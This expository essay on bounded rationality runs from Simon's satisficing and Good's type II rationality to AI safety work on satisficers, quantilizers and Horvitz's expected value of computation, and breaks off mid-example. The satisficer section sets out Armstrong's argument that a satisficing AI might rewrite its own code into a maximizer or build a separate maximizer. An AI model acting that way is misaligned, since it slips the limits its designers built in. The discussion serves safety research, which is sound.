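# Bounded Rationality in AI Safety and in Classical AI

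## Why no real reasoner can be perfectly rational

Every person and every computer has limited time, memory and computing power. Bounded rationality is the kind of rationality possible within those limits. The economist Herbert Simon began studying it in the 1950s. In a 1955 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he aimed to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behavior that suits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Economic man is the decision-maker in economic models, who knows all the options, foresees the consequences of each and can solve any optimization problem needed to find the best one.

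AI researchers inherited a slightly more modest ideal, in which a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence. This ideal ignores the time needed to work out which action that is. The agent acts on its own beliefs and need not know the future, so its choices can still turn out badly.

### Expected utility and what it takes for granted

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

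EU(A) = Σ p(S) × U(S), where S runs over the outcomes that action A might have.

Suppose an agent cares only about money and can choose between two gambles. One gives an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, so its expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. The other has the same outcomes but a two-thirds chance of the loss, so its expected utility is ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. The agent takes the first because its expected utility is higher. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its modern defense in 1944. They proved that anyone who can rank all gambles consistently, who wants no outcome infinitely more than another, and whose ranking of two gambles doesn't change when the same third gamble is mixed into both, chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

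The sum leaves out the effort of computing it. This is harmless with two gambles and two outcomes, because the arithmetic takes seconds and the gambles don't change in the meantime. It matters when there are many options, when their consequences branch, or when the situation changes during the calculation.

The theory does not strictly assume that deliberation takes no time or effort. As the computer scientist Jon Doyle explains in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), a choice is rational if it is the best one by the agent's own preferences, however the agent arrived at it. A traveler who copies a better-informed companion may choose perfectly without comparing any options. But an agent that is to choose perfectly in every situation, even without such a companion, needs some process that always finds the best action soon enough. In practice, anyone who applies the theory to such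 an agent treats that process as instantaneous.

The other thing the theory takes for granted is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the main builders of the theory, raised the difficulty himself in the 1960s with a bet on a remote digit of π. Put some numbers on it. The prize for naming the digit is €10, and the computer time to work it out costs €12. A guess has one chance in ten of being right, so it is worth €1 on average, while computing the digit brings in 10 − 12 = −2. The sensible person guesses. (Computing starts to pay only when it costs less than €9, the gap between a sure €10 and a guess worth €1.)

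Savage's theory does not allow the guess. The digit follows from the definition of π, so a perfectly rational agent, being logically omniscient, must give the true digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0, not the one-in-ten probability that made guessing reasonable. Savage asked whether someone could improve the theory by "making allowances within it for the cost of thinking", or whether the attempt would end in paradox. He suspected it would, but could not prove it. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who took up the question, called the problem entirely general.

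Even a small set of beliefs can be impractical to check for consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which a person has just 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking them would involve about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases and take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The large figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark 140 statements true or false.) Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte argued in 1995 that a policy of rejecting every claim that contradicts the evidence is unworkable for a reasoner who lacks logical omniscience, even one with unlimited computing resources.

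In 1983, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a way around Savage's problem. If the gambler imagines an accomplice who knows the digit of π but keeps it secret, the gambler can coherently be uncertain about what the accomplice knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this changes the subject, since the uncertainty is now about a person's knowledge rather than about π. The objection seems logically right, though it may not matter to a gambler. Either way, the proposal allows the gambler to be uncertain but doesn't determine how uncertain to be. That is the harder half of the problem of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet worked out.

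### A chess program that loses on time

Chess isolates the problem of deliberation time because both players can see the whole position. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) considers a personal computer playing human grandmasters under tournament rules. It is not hard to write a program that finds the right move. The program examines each legal move, each reply, and so on until every line ends in checkmate or a draw, then works backwards to the move that guarantees the best result against the best defense. This search is finite, so the program would eventually finish.

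A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but far too late to play it. Russell and Subramanian estimate that such a program could take up to 10⁵⁰ times too long. If the rules allowed a minute for the move, the search could take about 10³⁴ times the present age of the universe. The program never checks the clock during its search, so it would lose every game on time.

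The right move can therefore differ from the right behavior. A perfectly rational player, as defined above, is one whose moves, at the times it actually makes them, earn the most points on average against those opponents. Russell and Subramanian claim that no possible program plays this way, because a real machine usually cannot compute the optimal action before the next event arrives. They claim the same for any nontrivial environment.

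### Good's two types of rationality

The obvious repair is to include the time and effort of thinking in the expected-utility calculation. In a letter to *The American Statistician*, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), Good called this type II rationality and defined it as the recommendation "to maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing". He referred readers to his 1962 article on how rational a manager should be for the idea. Type I rationality is the older ideal, in which an agent maximizes expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort.

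If the cost of deliberation and the value of the outcome are measured in the same units, type I and type II agents differ by one term. A type I agent picks the action A with the highest EU(A). A type II agent picks the course of deliberation d, ending in an action A(d), with the highest EU(A(d)) − cost(d). On Savage's bet, the type II agent compares €1 for guessing with −€2 for computing. Subtracting the cost is only the simplest case. Doyle warns against treating costs as utilities, because the worth of a conclusion also depends on when the agent reaches it and what the agent needs it for.

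Good's definition also loosens the assumption of logical omniscience. He wrote that type II rationality involves recognizing that one can revise one's judgments, and that this leads at most to consistency among mature judgments. A reasoner may therefore reach consistency late, if at all. In the letter's example of type II reasoning, a statistician whose honest opinion is a range of probabilities may still use a single sharp number because it is simpler. Good counted himself among such statisticians.

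Good did not specify exactly what the agent should maximize over. Russell and Subramanian tentatively read him as comparing all the deliberations an agent could undertake for one decision. In chess with a fixed time per move, a type II player would then run whichever sequence of steps leads to the best move within the time limit. This ideal is odd because the best sequence will usually find the move a type I player would make, but only by accident, and a little more searching might lead the program to choose a different move. Finding the best sequence also takes computation, which the formula doesn't account for. Good did propose a fairly simple rule for controlling a chess search, which Russell and Subramanian call nearly practical and far from optimal.

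### Four standards

They drew on these difficulties to define four standards that a designer might hold a system to. All four involve doing the best thing in some sense, but differ in what the designer is choosing from.

*Perfect rationality* requires an agent's action at every instant to maximize expected utility given what it has observed, even if it needs time to work out which action is best. No chess program on a real computer meets this standard.

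A system has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate, however long that takes. The exhaustive chess program is an example. Russell and Subramanian thought AI researchers had been working to this standard since 1958, when John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed that a machine should take actions it can show will reach its goals. They granted that McCarthy was probably right, so early on, to want to settle what a system could do in principle before worrying about speed. Calculative rationality is also adequate when the situation doesn't change while the system deliberates.

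A system with *metalevel rationality* finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision, where the action must result from the computations. Metalevel rationality is the same as type II rationality, and it has the same problem, because choosing the computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Approximations still work well. Chess programs have long used rules that limit how far ahead they look, and a good rule takes almost no computation to apply. In 1995, however, designers had no theory for determining which rule was best.

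*Bounded optimality* applies to programs. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on its machine and in its environments, as any other program that machine can run. In the chess case, it is the program that scores the most points on average against those grandmasters, out of all the programs the computer could run. It may blunder in some positions, and it need not explicitly weigh costs and benefits. Because the comparison covers only programs that the machine can run, it is always possible to meet the standard, although finding the best program can still be hard. Russell and Subramanian defend the shift to programs by noting that programs produce both actions and computations, and that programs are what designers control. They add that bounded optimality and type II rationality coincide for an agent that faces a single decision in a single situation.

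Some philosophers would keep perfect rationality as the ideal and ask real agents to come as close to it as they can, just as physicists teach mechanics without friction and bring friction in later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this view and the reply that physicists go on to correct the frictionless model, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. Russell and Subramanian have a more practical worry. They believe, though they admit they have not proved it, that a designer who begins with a program that is right in principle and then speeds it up may be starting in the wrong place and may never arrive at the best program for the machine. The chess example supports a weaker point, that closeness to the ideal is hard to measure, because the exhaustive program is perfect when judged by the moves it chooses, yet it never scores a point.

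### Two groups of researchers

The older of the two groups runs from Simon to Russell and Subramanian. Simon mainly wanted to describe more accurately how people and firms decide, and his best-known proposal was satisficing, which means stopping the search once an option is good enough. (Doyle credits the term "bounded rationality" to Simon's 1955 paper, the Stanford encyclopedia to a 1957 work.) Good, writing from 1962 on, wanted sound principles for people who reason with probabilities. In the 1980s AI researchers took up the subject. They wanted machines that act well under time pressure, and a theory that engineers could use to build them. In 1987 Eric Horvitz introduced flexible algorithms, which can stop at any moment and give better answers the longer they run, and used the phrase "bounded optimality". Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a method in 1989 for estimating how a single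 computation will affect an agent's intentions, and in 1991 they tied bounded optimality to the agent's program. Russell and Devika Subramanian supplied the formal definitions and the first proofs in 1995. They even suggested that AI could be defined as the study of bounded optimality, though they conceded that this claim might not last.

The newer group formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. Its members worry that AI systems may one day be far more capable than people and may not do what people want. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote a research agenda for the institute that listed logical uncertainty among its open problems. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced the logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical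 statements before it has proved or refuted them. In 2018 Garrabrant and Abram Demski described the embedded agent, which is a physical part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. Caspar Oesterheld, working with Demski and Vincent Conitzer, later extended the approach to choice. People in the field call this work agent foundations, meaning the mathematical and philosophical study of idealized agents as a contribution to AI safety. It aims more at understanding than at engineering. These researchers want to know what a powerful but finite machine will believe and do before anyone builds one, and a theory that describes only logically omniscient agents is a poor guide to that.

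Classical AI researchers asked which computations are worth the resources they use, while safety researchers asked what a reasoner should believe before its computations are finished. Savage's gambler needs both answers, because he has to decide whether to compute the digit, and to do that he needs a sensible probability for a digit he has not yet computed. This raises the questions of how far the older work already answers what the safety researchers were asking, and whether they neglected it.

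## Simon's satisficing and the satisficers of AI safety

Satisficing, or stopping the search at an option that is good enough, is the oldest and simplest proposal for reasoning within limits. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out the idea in 1955, and in 1956 he named it by combining "satisfy" and "suffice". More than half a century later, AI safety researchers used the word for a machine that aims for enough instead of as much as possible, and asked whether such a machine would be less dangerous.

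### The model of 1955

Simon saw no evidence that people in complex situations put a value on every outcome and calculate expected utilities, so he looked for shortcuts that people seem to use and that greatly reduce the computation.

Simon's main shortcut replaces the scale of values with just two, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A homeowner, for example, might regard any offer of at least $15,000 as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory. Psychologists already called such a dividing line the aspiration level.

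One objection is that the homeowner would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, though both are above the line. Simon answered that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. Buyers often come one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before hearing from the next. Two values are enough to decide whether to take the current offer. They may also be a fair approximation to a finer scale when extra money matters less and less.

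In the full rule, the chooser first picks a set of outcomes that would all be satisfactory, then looks for an option whose every possible outcome lies in that set. Such an option guarantees a satisfactory result, and the chooser can find it without using probabilities. A chess player might start from some clearly won positions, find a move that seems to lead to one, and check the opponent's replies. If any reply avoids those positions, the player drops the move and tries another. Simon tested this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and his procedure examined fewer than 100. The saving in search depends on the player recognizing enough of the won positions.

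The same shortcut also works when goals have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets all three, without working out how much salary a better climate is worth.

If the standards never changed, the search might find nothing, or might stop at a mediocre option when much better ones were plentiful. Simon therefore let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. He called this "a vague principle" and noted that one could make it precise in several ways. A searcher who finds nothing can also widen the search instead of lowering its standards, and more persistent searchers do this more. When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could compute, they were extremely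 reluctant to keep to the options he had listed and tried to invent safer ones.

The 1955 paper deals mainly with the chooser, and its 1956 sequel turns to the environment. Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes Simon's autobiography on an organism that searches its "life maze" and has several needs with no common measure. Simple ways of choosing are enough to keep it alive. Simon saw a parallel in natural selection, which he thought predicts only that survivors will be fitter than the competitors that lost.

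### The right answer and a reasonable way of looking for it

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon named the difference between his approach and the economists'. Behavior is substantively rational when it suits the goal in the circumstances, however the person arrived at it, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

In the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements at known prices, substantive rationality concerns the diet itself, for which there is only one right answer. Procedural rationality concerns the method of finding that diet, including whether it takes a reasonable amount of work. The distinction hardly matters here, because good methods find the exact answer. It matters a great deal for a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶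 round trips, far too many to check. Simon argued that a useful theory for the salesman is a theory of efficient procedures for finding good routes.

A guessing experiment shows how much the two can differ. Subjects see a random sequence of symbols, 70% of them X and 30% O, and earn a reward for each correct prediction. Someone who always predicts X is right 70% of the time, but subjects almost never do this. They look for a pattern and end up guessing X about 70% of the time, so they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their answers are substantively wrong. An economist who knew only their goal and the sequence would have predicted the wrong behavior, and would have needed to know their procedure to do better.

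Simon counted two different practices as satisficing. One is to simplify a problem until it can be solved exactly. He and three colleagues did this for factories that had to set production levels while sales fluctuated. They assumed quadratic costs, so a manager needed only the average sales forecast and a short calculation. The resulting plan is optimal in the simplified model, but Simon claimed only that it would be acceptable in the real factory. The other practice is to keep the realistic detail and accept a solution that is good enough.

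### Is satisficing only optimization with search costs?

Economists had a reply to this. George Stigler's influential 1961 analysis describes a used-car buyer who keeps looking until the expected gain from one more look falls to the cost of looking. This buyer seems to be satisficing but is optimizing.

A small example makes the objection concrete. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each look costs 0.02. A seller who could settle for a has a chance 1 − a of a better offer at the next look, and a better offer beats a by (1 − a)/2 on average. The expected gain from looking again is therefore (1 − a)²/2. The best threshold is the one at which this gain equals the cost:

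(1 − a)²/2 = 0.02, so 1 − a = 0.2 and a = 0.8.

One offer in five reaches 0.8, so the seller looks five times on average, pays 0.1 for the looks, and accepts an offer averaging 0.9. The net result is 0.8. Other thresholds do worse:

| Accept at or above | Average looks | Average accepted offer | Cost of looking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
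| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

A seller who follows the best rule behaves exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8.

Simon knew this before Stigler wrote. In an appendix to the 1955 paper he derived the optimal acceptance price for a house. (His Nobel lecture places the proof in the 1956 paper.) Each day, the seller should refuse any offer below the price she can expect if she waits. The appendix has no charge for looking, but it has a final day on which the house is certain to sell. If offers again fall evenly between 0 and 1, the seller expects 0.5 on the last day. The day before, she should refuse anything below 0.5, which gives her an expected price of ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625. The day before that, she should refuse anything below 0.625, and so on back to the first day.

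The calculation requires facts that sellers rarely have. Simon pointed out that once the acceptance price is set, the seller only has to compare offers with it, but to set that price optimally she needs "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers on every later day. His interest in the subject began with people who lacked this kind of information. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled studying Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35, when the school board and the public works department ran them together. The two heads kept disagreeing about how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. Simon's textbooks said they should balance the return on an extra dollar spent on each. They couldn't, because nobody could measure those returns, and one of them saw a playground as a green space while the other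 saw it as a place for children to play together.

Suppose the seller computes a threshold of 0.8, but the market is worse than she thought, with offers between 0 and 0.5. She never sells, and she pays 0.02 a day for as long as she holds out. A seller who knew the market would set a threshold of about 0.36 and net about 0.36 on average. Now take a seller of the kind Simon described, who starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. If she starts at 0.9 and comes down by 0.1 after every offer she refuses, she sells the house in this market and nets about 0.22 on average. In the market the first seller expected, she nets about 0.74, slightly less than the 0.80 the first seller would get.

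A defender of optimization can say that the optimizer should have assigned probabilities to good and bad markets and revised them with each offer. She would then do better than a seller who lowers her price by an arbitrary 0.1, provided her probabilities were sensible. But she would need a way to arrive at those probabilities, and the calculation is harder than the one she started with. Simon granted in 1976 that any satisficing procedure can be formally described as an optimal one by adding a cost of computation and computing the best point to stop. He thought this description missed that the problem had become one of devising workable procedures for making reasonable choices.

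His reply refutes the claim that satisficing is just optimization under another name. The same behavior may fit both descriptions, but satisficing is the only one the seller can carry out with what she knows. The reply doesn't help her choose between satisficing rules, though. The model doesn't determine whether she should start at 0.9 or 0.7, or come down by 0.1 or 0.3.

Russell and Subramanian made a similar complaint in 1995. They wrote that Simon's work helps to describe how people and organizations behave but supplies no general framework for prescribing how a limited agent should behave. A designer can calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, as in the example, but the agent is always a satisficer, and the theory doesn't show when some other kind of program would do better. The complaint is fair, but Simon did point to where a prescriptive theory might come from. He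 called computational mathematics, which compares the efficiency of different methods for solving a problem, a normative theory of procedural rationality.

### Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer

Simon's satisficer stops searching because looking further takes too much effort. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was interested in machines that stop because they might be safer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he started from the worry that a powerful machine told to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a harmless goal, would turn everything it could reach into paperclips. A machine built to make only a certain number looks safer.

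Armstrong's satisficer is satisfied once its *expected* utility reaches a target. If the target is 9 paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made 10, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Armstrong distinguished it from a maximizer whose utility stops rising at some number of paperclips. That maximizer can always become slightly more certain that it has enough, so it might keep counting them over and over.

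He argued that the satisficer has an easy way to reach its target, which is to rewrite itself as a maximizer. A maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes picks another. So, unless others punish maximizers for being maximizers:

E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists).

If a satisficer has a plan that would reach its target, a maximizer with the same goal would reach it too. The plan may be complicated, while rewriting its own code to become a maximizer may be simple for a machine that can already improve itself. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-made rules against such rewriting, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

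The inequality proves less than the title claims. It shows only that becoming a maximizer is one acceptable way to reach the target, and a machine that already expects to reach the target has no reason to change. Commenters on the post made this objection, and Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer satisfies the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not.

One commenter, BruceyB, gave a case where it does not. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and is about to play a game. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so she would expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She can therefore meet her target in expectation only by rewriting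 herself as a maximizer before the toss.

The example depends on Sally deciding again after the toss. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the first prize and would reach 9 without rewriting anything. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that can commit this way already behaves like a maximizer, which is true in Sally's game. Another commenter pointed out that when several strategies meet the target, such an agent may still choose any of them.

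A target for expected utility also permits absurd gambles. One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, so it meets a target of 9, though it will almost certainly produce none. A machine that counts only the first 9 paperclips would reject the gamble. Armstrong agreed, but he called that machine a maximizer and thought the remaining disagreement was about words.

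Simon's 1955 rule differs from both in requiring every possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory, so the long shot fails. No strategy guarantees Sally 9 paperclips, so a satisficer of Simon's kind would lower her aspiration to 8, which she is certain to get without rewriting herself. The rule would still allow her to become a maximizer, since that also guarantees 8.

A satisficer's choice depends on which option she happens to examine first, and Simon admitted that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined". This leaves a gap in predictions about people, but in a powerful machine it is a hazard, because the first satisfactory option might be disastrous. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that even a machine that can't change its own code might build a separate maximizer to do the work. Armstrong tried requiring that expected utility never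 fall below the target, and found that the machine would blind itself or turn itself off once it reached the target, because no new information could then lower its estimate. The *Satisficer* index on the LessWrong forum lists three further posts by him from March 2015, including one on the undefined behavior of satisficers. A February 2026 forum post about how AI models might come to have open-ended goals still links to the original argument.

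### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed an agent that chooses among good options with controlled randomness. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her work with the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The stated goal leaves out something its operators care about. A maximizer will look for whatever scores highest on that goal, including actions that score high because they ignore what was left out.

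Taylor's quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks the actions by the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from that distribution. If the goal is to make money, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 acts as the trader would on one of their most profitable 10% of days. With q = 1 it imitates the trader. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer over the actions the trader might take.

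The safety guarantee follows in a few lines. Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Throwing away all but the top fraction q and scaling up the rest multiplies the probability of each surviving action by 1/q, and the discarded actions get zero. (If an action straddles the boundary, only part of it survives.) So for every action:

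Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm an action does that the stated goal leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, only that it is never negative. Then:

expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under D.

If the trusted distribution does an expected harm of 0.001 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01.

The bound is a worst case that can be reached. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, all equally likely in the trusted distribution, with scores on the stated goal running from 0.001 to 1. The top-scoring action causes a crash with a harm of 1, and the others are harmless.

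| q | Actions it chooses among | Average score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.996 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 (maximizer) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going from imitation to q = 0.1 nearly doubles the score. Each later step multiplies the harm by ten and adds almost nothing to the score.

Taylor also proved that no other method does better under the same restriction. Suppose a designer forbids the agent from taking any action more than t times as often as the trusted distribution would. According to *When to use quantilization*, the best policy for the stated goal then gives the top actions t times their trusted probability and the rest zero, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the agent gets the highest score by giving the best actions as much probability as the limit allows before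 moving on to the next.

Developers of language models already use a looser restriction of this type. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model on people's judgments of its answers and penalize it for drifting from its original behavior. A commenter on *Explained Simply* makes this comparison and argues that Taylor's work matters because it proves that quantilizing is optimal. The restrictions differ because the training penalty applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is an average over actions, while the quantilizer's ceiling applies to each action separately. In the example with 1,000 actions, a policy could have the same KL divergence from the trusted distribution as the quantilizer with q = 0.1 and still cause the crash about 43% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

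The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If human traders cause a crash once in a million actions, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 might cause one in every 100,000, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a crash is. The guarantee also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. A trade that is harmless when one person makes it occasionally may do harm when a machine makes it all day.

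Repeated decisions weaken the quantilizer's guarantee further. A human trader picks an action from the top tenth ten times in a row only once in 10¹⁰ attempts, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so every time. If some harm arises only from a run of ten such actions, the quantilizer can make it 10¹⁰ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to agents that make many decisions in a changing situation, under an assumption that restricts how costs depend on one another. Under this assumption, the best policy can be computed in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

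### Aiming at a number

Another approach drops the assumption that more is better. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces a family of algorithms whose simplest goal is to make the expected value of some variable *equal* to a target. Suppose one action would produce 4 paperclips on average and another 12, and the target is 9. An agent can meet the target by taking the second action with probability 5/8, since 3/8 × 4 + 5/8 × 12 = 9.

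Armstrong's inequality is not a problem for such an agent, because a maximizer would take the second action every time and produce 12, which misses the target just as 6 does. Long shots are still a problem, because a 9 in 10¹⁰¹ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of exactly 9. The agent usually has many ways to hit its target, some of them reckless, so its designers still need a rule for choosing among them.

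### Costly search and doubtful goals

Simon's house seller is a quantilizer. If she accepts the first offer of at least 0.8, and offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the price she accepts is a random draw from the top fifth of all offers, which is quantilizing with q = 0.2. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore applies to her. If some buyers have a hidden defect, such as a habit of not paying, she is at most five times as likely to end up with one as if she had taken an offer at random. On average, she sees five offers, including the one she accepts.

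The two theories give different advice when the cost of looking falls. Suppose it falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. The best threshold rises to 0.98, so she now looks fifty times on average, and the limit on her risk of a bad buyer rises from five times to fifty. If she stopped early only because of the cost of looking, she is right to go on. Simon's aspiration levels also rise when good options are plentiful, and he thought that adjusting them might in the long run amount to optimal choice with search costs included. A satisficer of his kind would therefore come to resemble a maximizer as its computers got faster.

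The right q for a quantilizer depends on how much harm the stated goal might overlook and how far the designer trusts the distribution of actions, so the designer has no reason to change q when computing gets cheaper. Even if the goal captured everything that mattered and the best action took no effort to find, a quantilizer would still pick a random action from the top tenth. The limit on the house seller's risk holds because her offers come from ordinary buyers, not merely because she stops early. If she searched for buyers with a program that was very good at finding high offers, some of those offers might be high because the buyers did not intend to pay, and the same threshold of 0.8 would no longer limit her risk.

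## Horvitz on how long a computation should run

A program working out an answer must decide when to stop computing, much as Simon's house seller had to decide when to stop collecting offers. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz, then a doctoral student in medical computing at Stanford, argued that the program should make this decision by expected utility. He distrusted satisficing because he thought such simple rules can do far worse than a fuller analysis, and that the losses matter most when the stakes are high. He preferred to keep the standard theory and extend it to the reasoner's own computing, in the spirit of Good's type II rationality.

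### Answers that improve with time

An algorithm's partial results are often useful. For example, a librarian chasing overdue books can start work with a file in which only the most overdue borrowers are sorted. Yet computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by how long it takes to finish, which makes sense only if partial results are worthless.

Horvitz therefore wanted algorithms with three properties, which he together called flexibility. More computing should improve the result, a small change in computing time should change the result only slightly, and with enough time the algorithm should reach the exact answer. In his dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), Horvitz compared ordinary algorithms to a bad pricing scheme in which a buyer who can't afford the full price gets nothing.

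Flexibility has its own disadvantage, because producing usable partial results takes extra work. Suppose an ordinary algorithm gives a perfect answer, worth 1, after three seconds and nothing before then. A flexible one gives an answer worth 1 − e^(−t) after t seconds. If the answer is due in exactly four seconds, the ordinary algorithm is slightly better, at 1 against 0.98. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next six seconds, the ordinary algorithm has an even chance of finishing and is worth 0.5 on average, while the flexible one is worth about 0.83.

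Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy published a similar idea in 1988. They were studying planners that must respond to predicted events and have varying amounts of time to prepare. They proposed procedures that a planner can interrupt at any point and still get a result, whose value depends on the time spent. They called these procedures anytime algorithms, the name most people now use.

### The stopping rule

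Horvitz judged a computation by the value its answer would have if producing it took no time or other resources, and by the value lost in producing it, mainly through delay. In the simplest case, the net value is the first minus the second, as for Good's type II agent. The program should then stop when another moment of computing would add no more value than it loses, the same rule Stigler's car buyer follows.

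Take the flexible algorithm above and let each second of delay cost 0.05. The net value is 1 − e^(−t) − 0.05t. The answer improves at a rate of e^(−t) per second, so the program should stop when

e^(−t) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 seconds.

After about 3 seconds, the answer is worth 0.95 and the delay has reduced that by 0.15, leaving a net value of 0.80. If each second of delay reduces the value by 0.10 instead of 0.05, the program should stop at ln 10, or about 2.3 seconds, with a net value of 0.67.

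| Cost per second | Best time to stop (seconds) | Value of the answer | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each doubling of the cost shortens the best running time by about 0.7 seconds, until at a cost of 1 per second the program shouldn't start. Small errors in timing do little harm. At a cost of 0.05, stopping a second early still nets 0.76, and stopping a second late nets 0.78. A rough estimate of the best time is therefore good enough, which helps because estimating it also takes time.

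Weighing only the next moment's gain against the loss from delay works here because each second adds less than the one before. This rule fails for the ordinary algorithm, whose first moments add nothing. A program that followed the rule would never start the algorithm, although running it for three seconds would give a net gain of 0.85. The rule also changes with the kind of time pressure. If delay does no harm until a fixed deadline, the program should use all the time it has.

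A real program doesn't know in advance how good its answer will be, so Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, stated the rule in terms of expectations. They defined the expected value of computation (EVC) as

EVC(t) = expected utility of the best action after t more seconds, counting the delay − utility of the best action now.

The program should act as soon as no amount of further computing has a positive expected value of computation (EVC). A computation has value only if its result might change what the program does.

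### Protos and the patient with two possible diagnoses

Horvitz tested the theory with a program called Protos, which recommended treatments in simulated emergencies. In one set of cases, a patient suddenly has very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. A doctor has narrowed the cause to either failure of the heart's main pumping chamber or too little blood (hypovolemia), perhaps from bleeding or dehydration. Doctors treat hypovolemia with fluids and heart failure with a drug that removes fluid from the body, and the wrong treatment can kill the patient.

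Horvitz gave the four possible outcomes these utilities at the start of the emergency:

| | Patient has hypovolemia | Patient has heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Give fluids | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Remove fluid | 0.40 | 0.20 |

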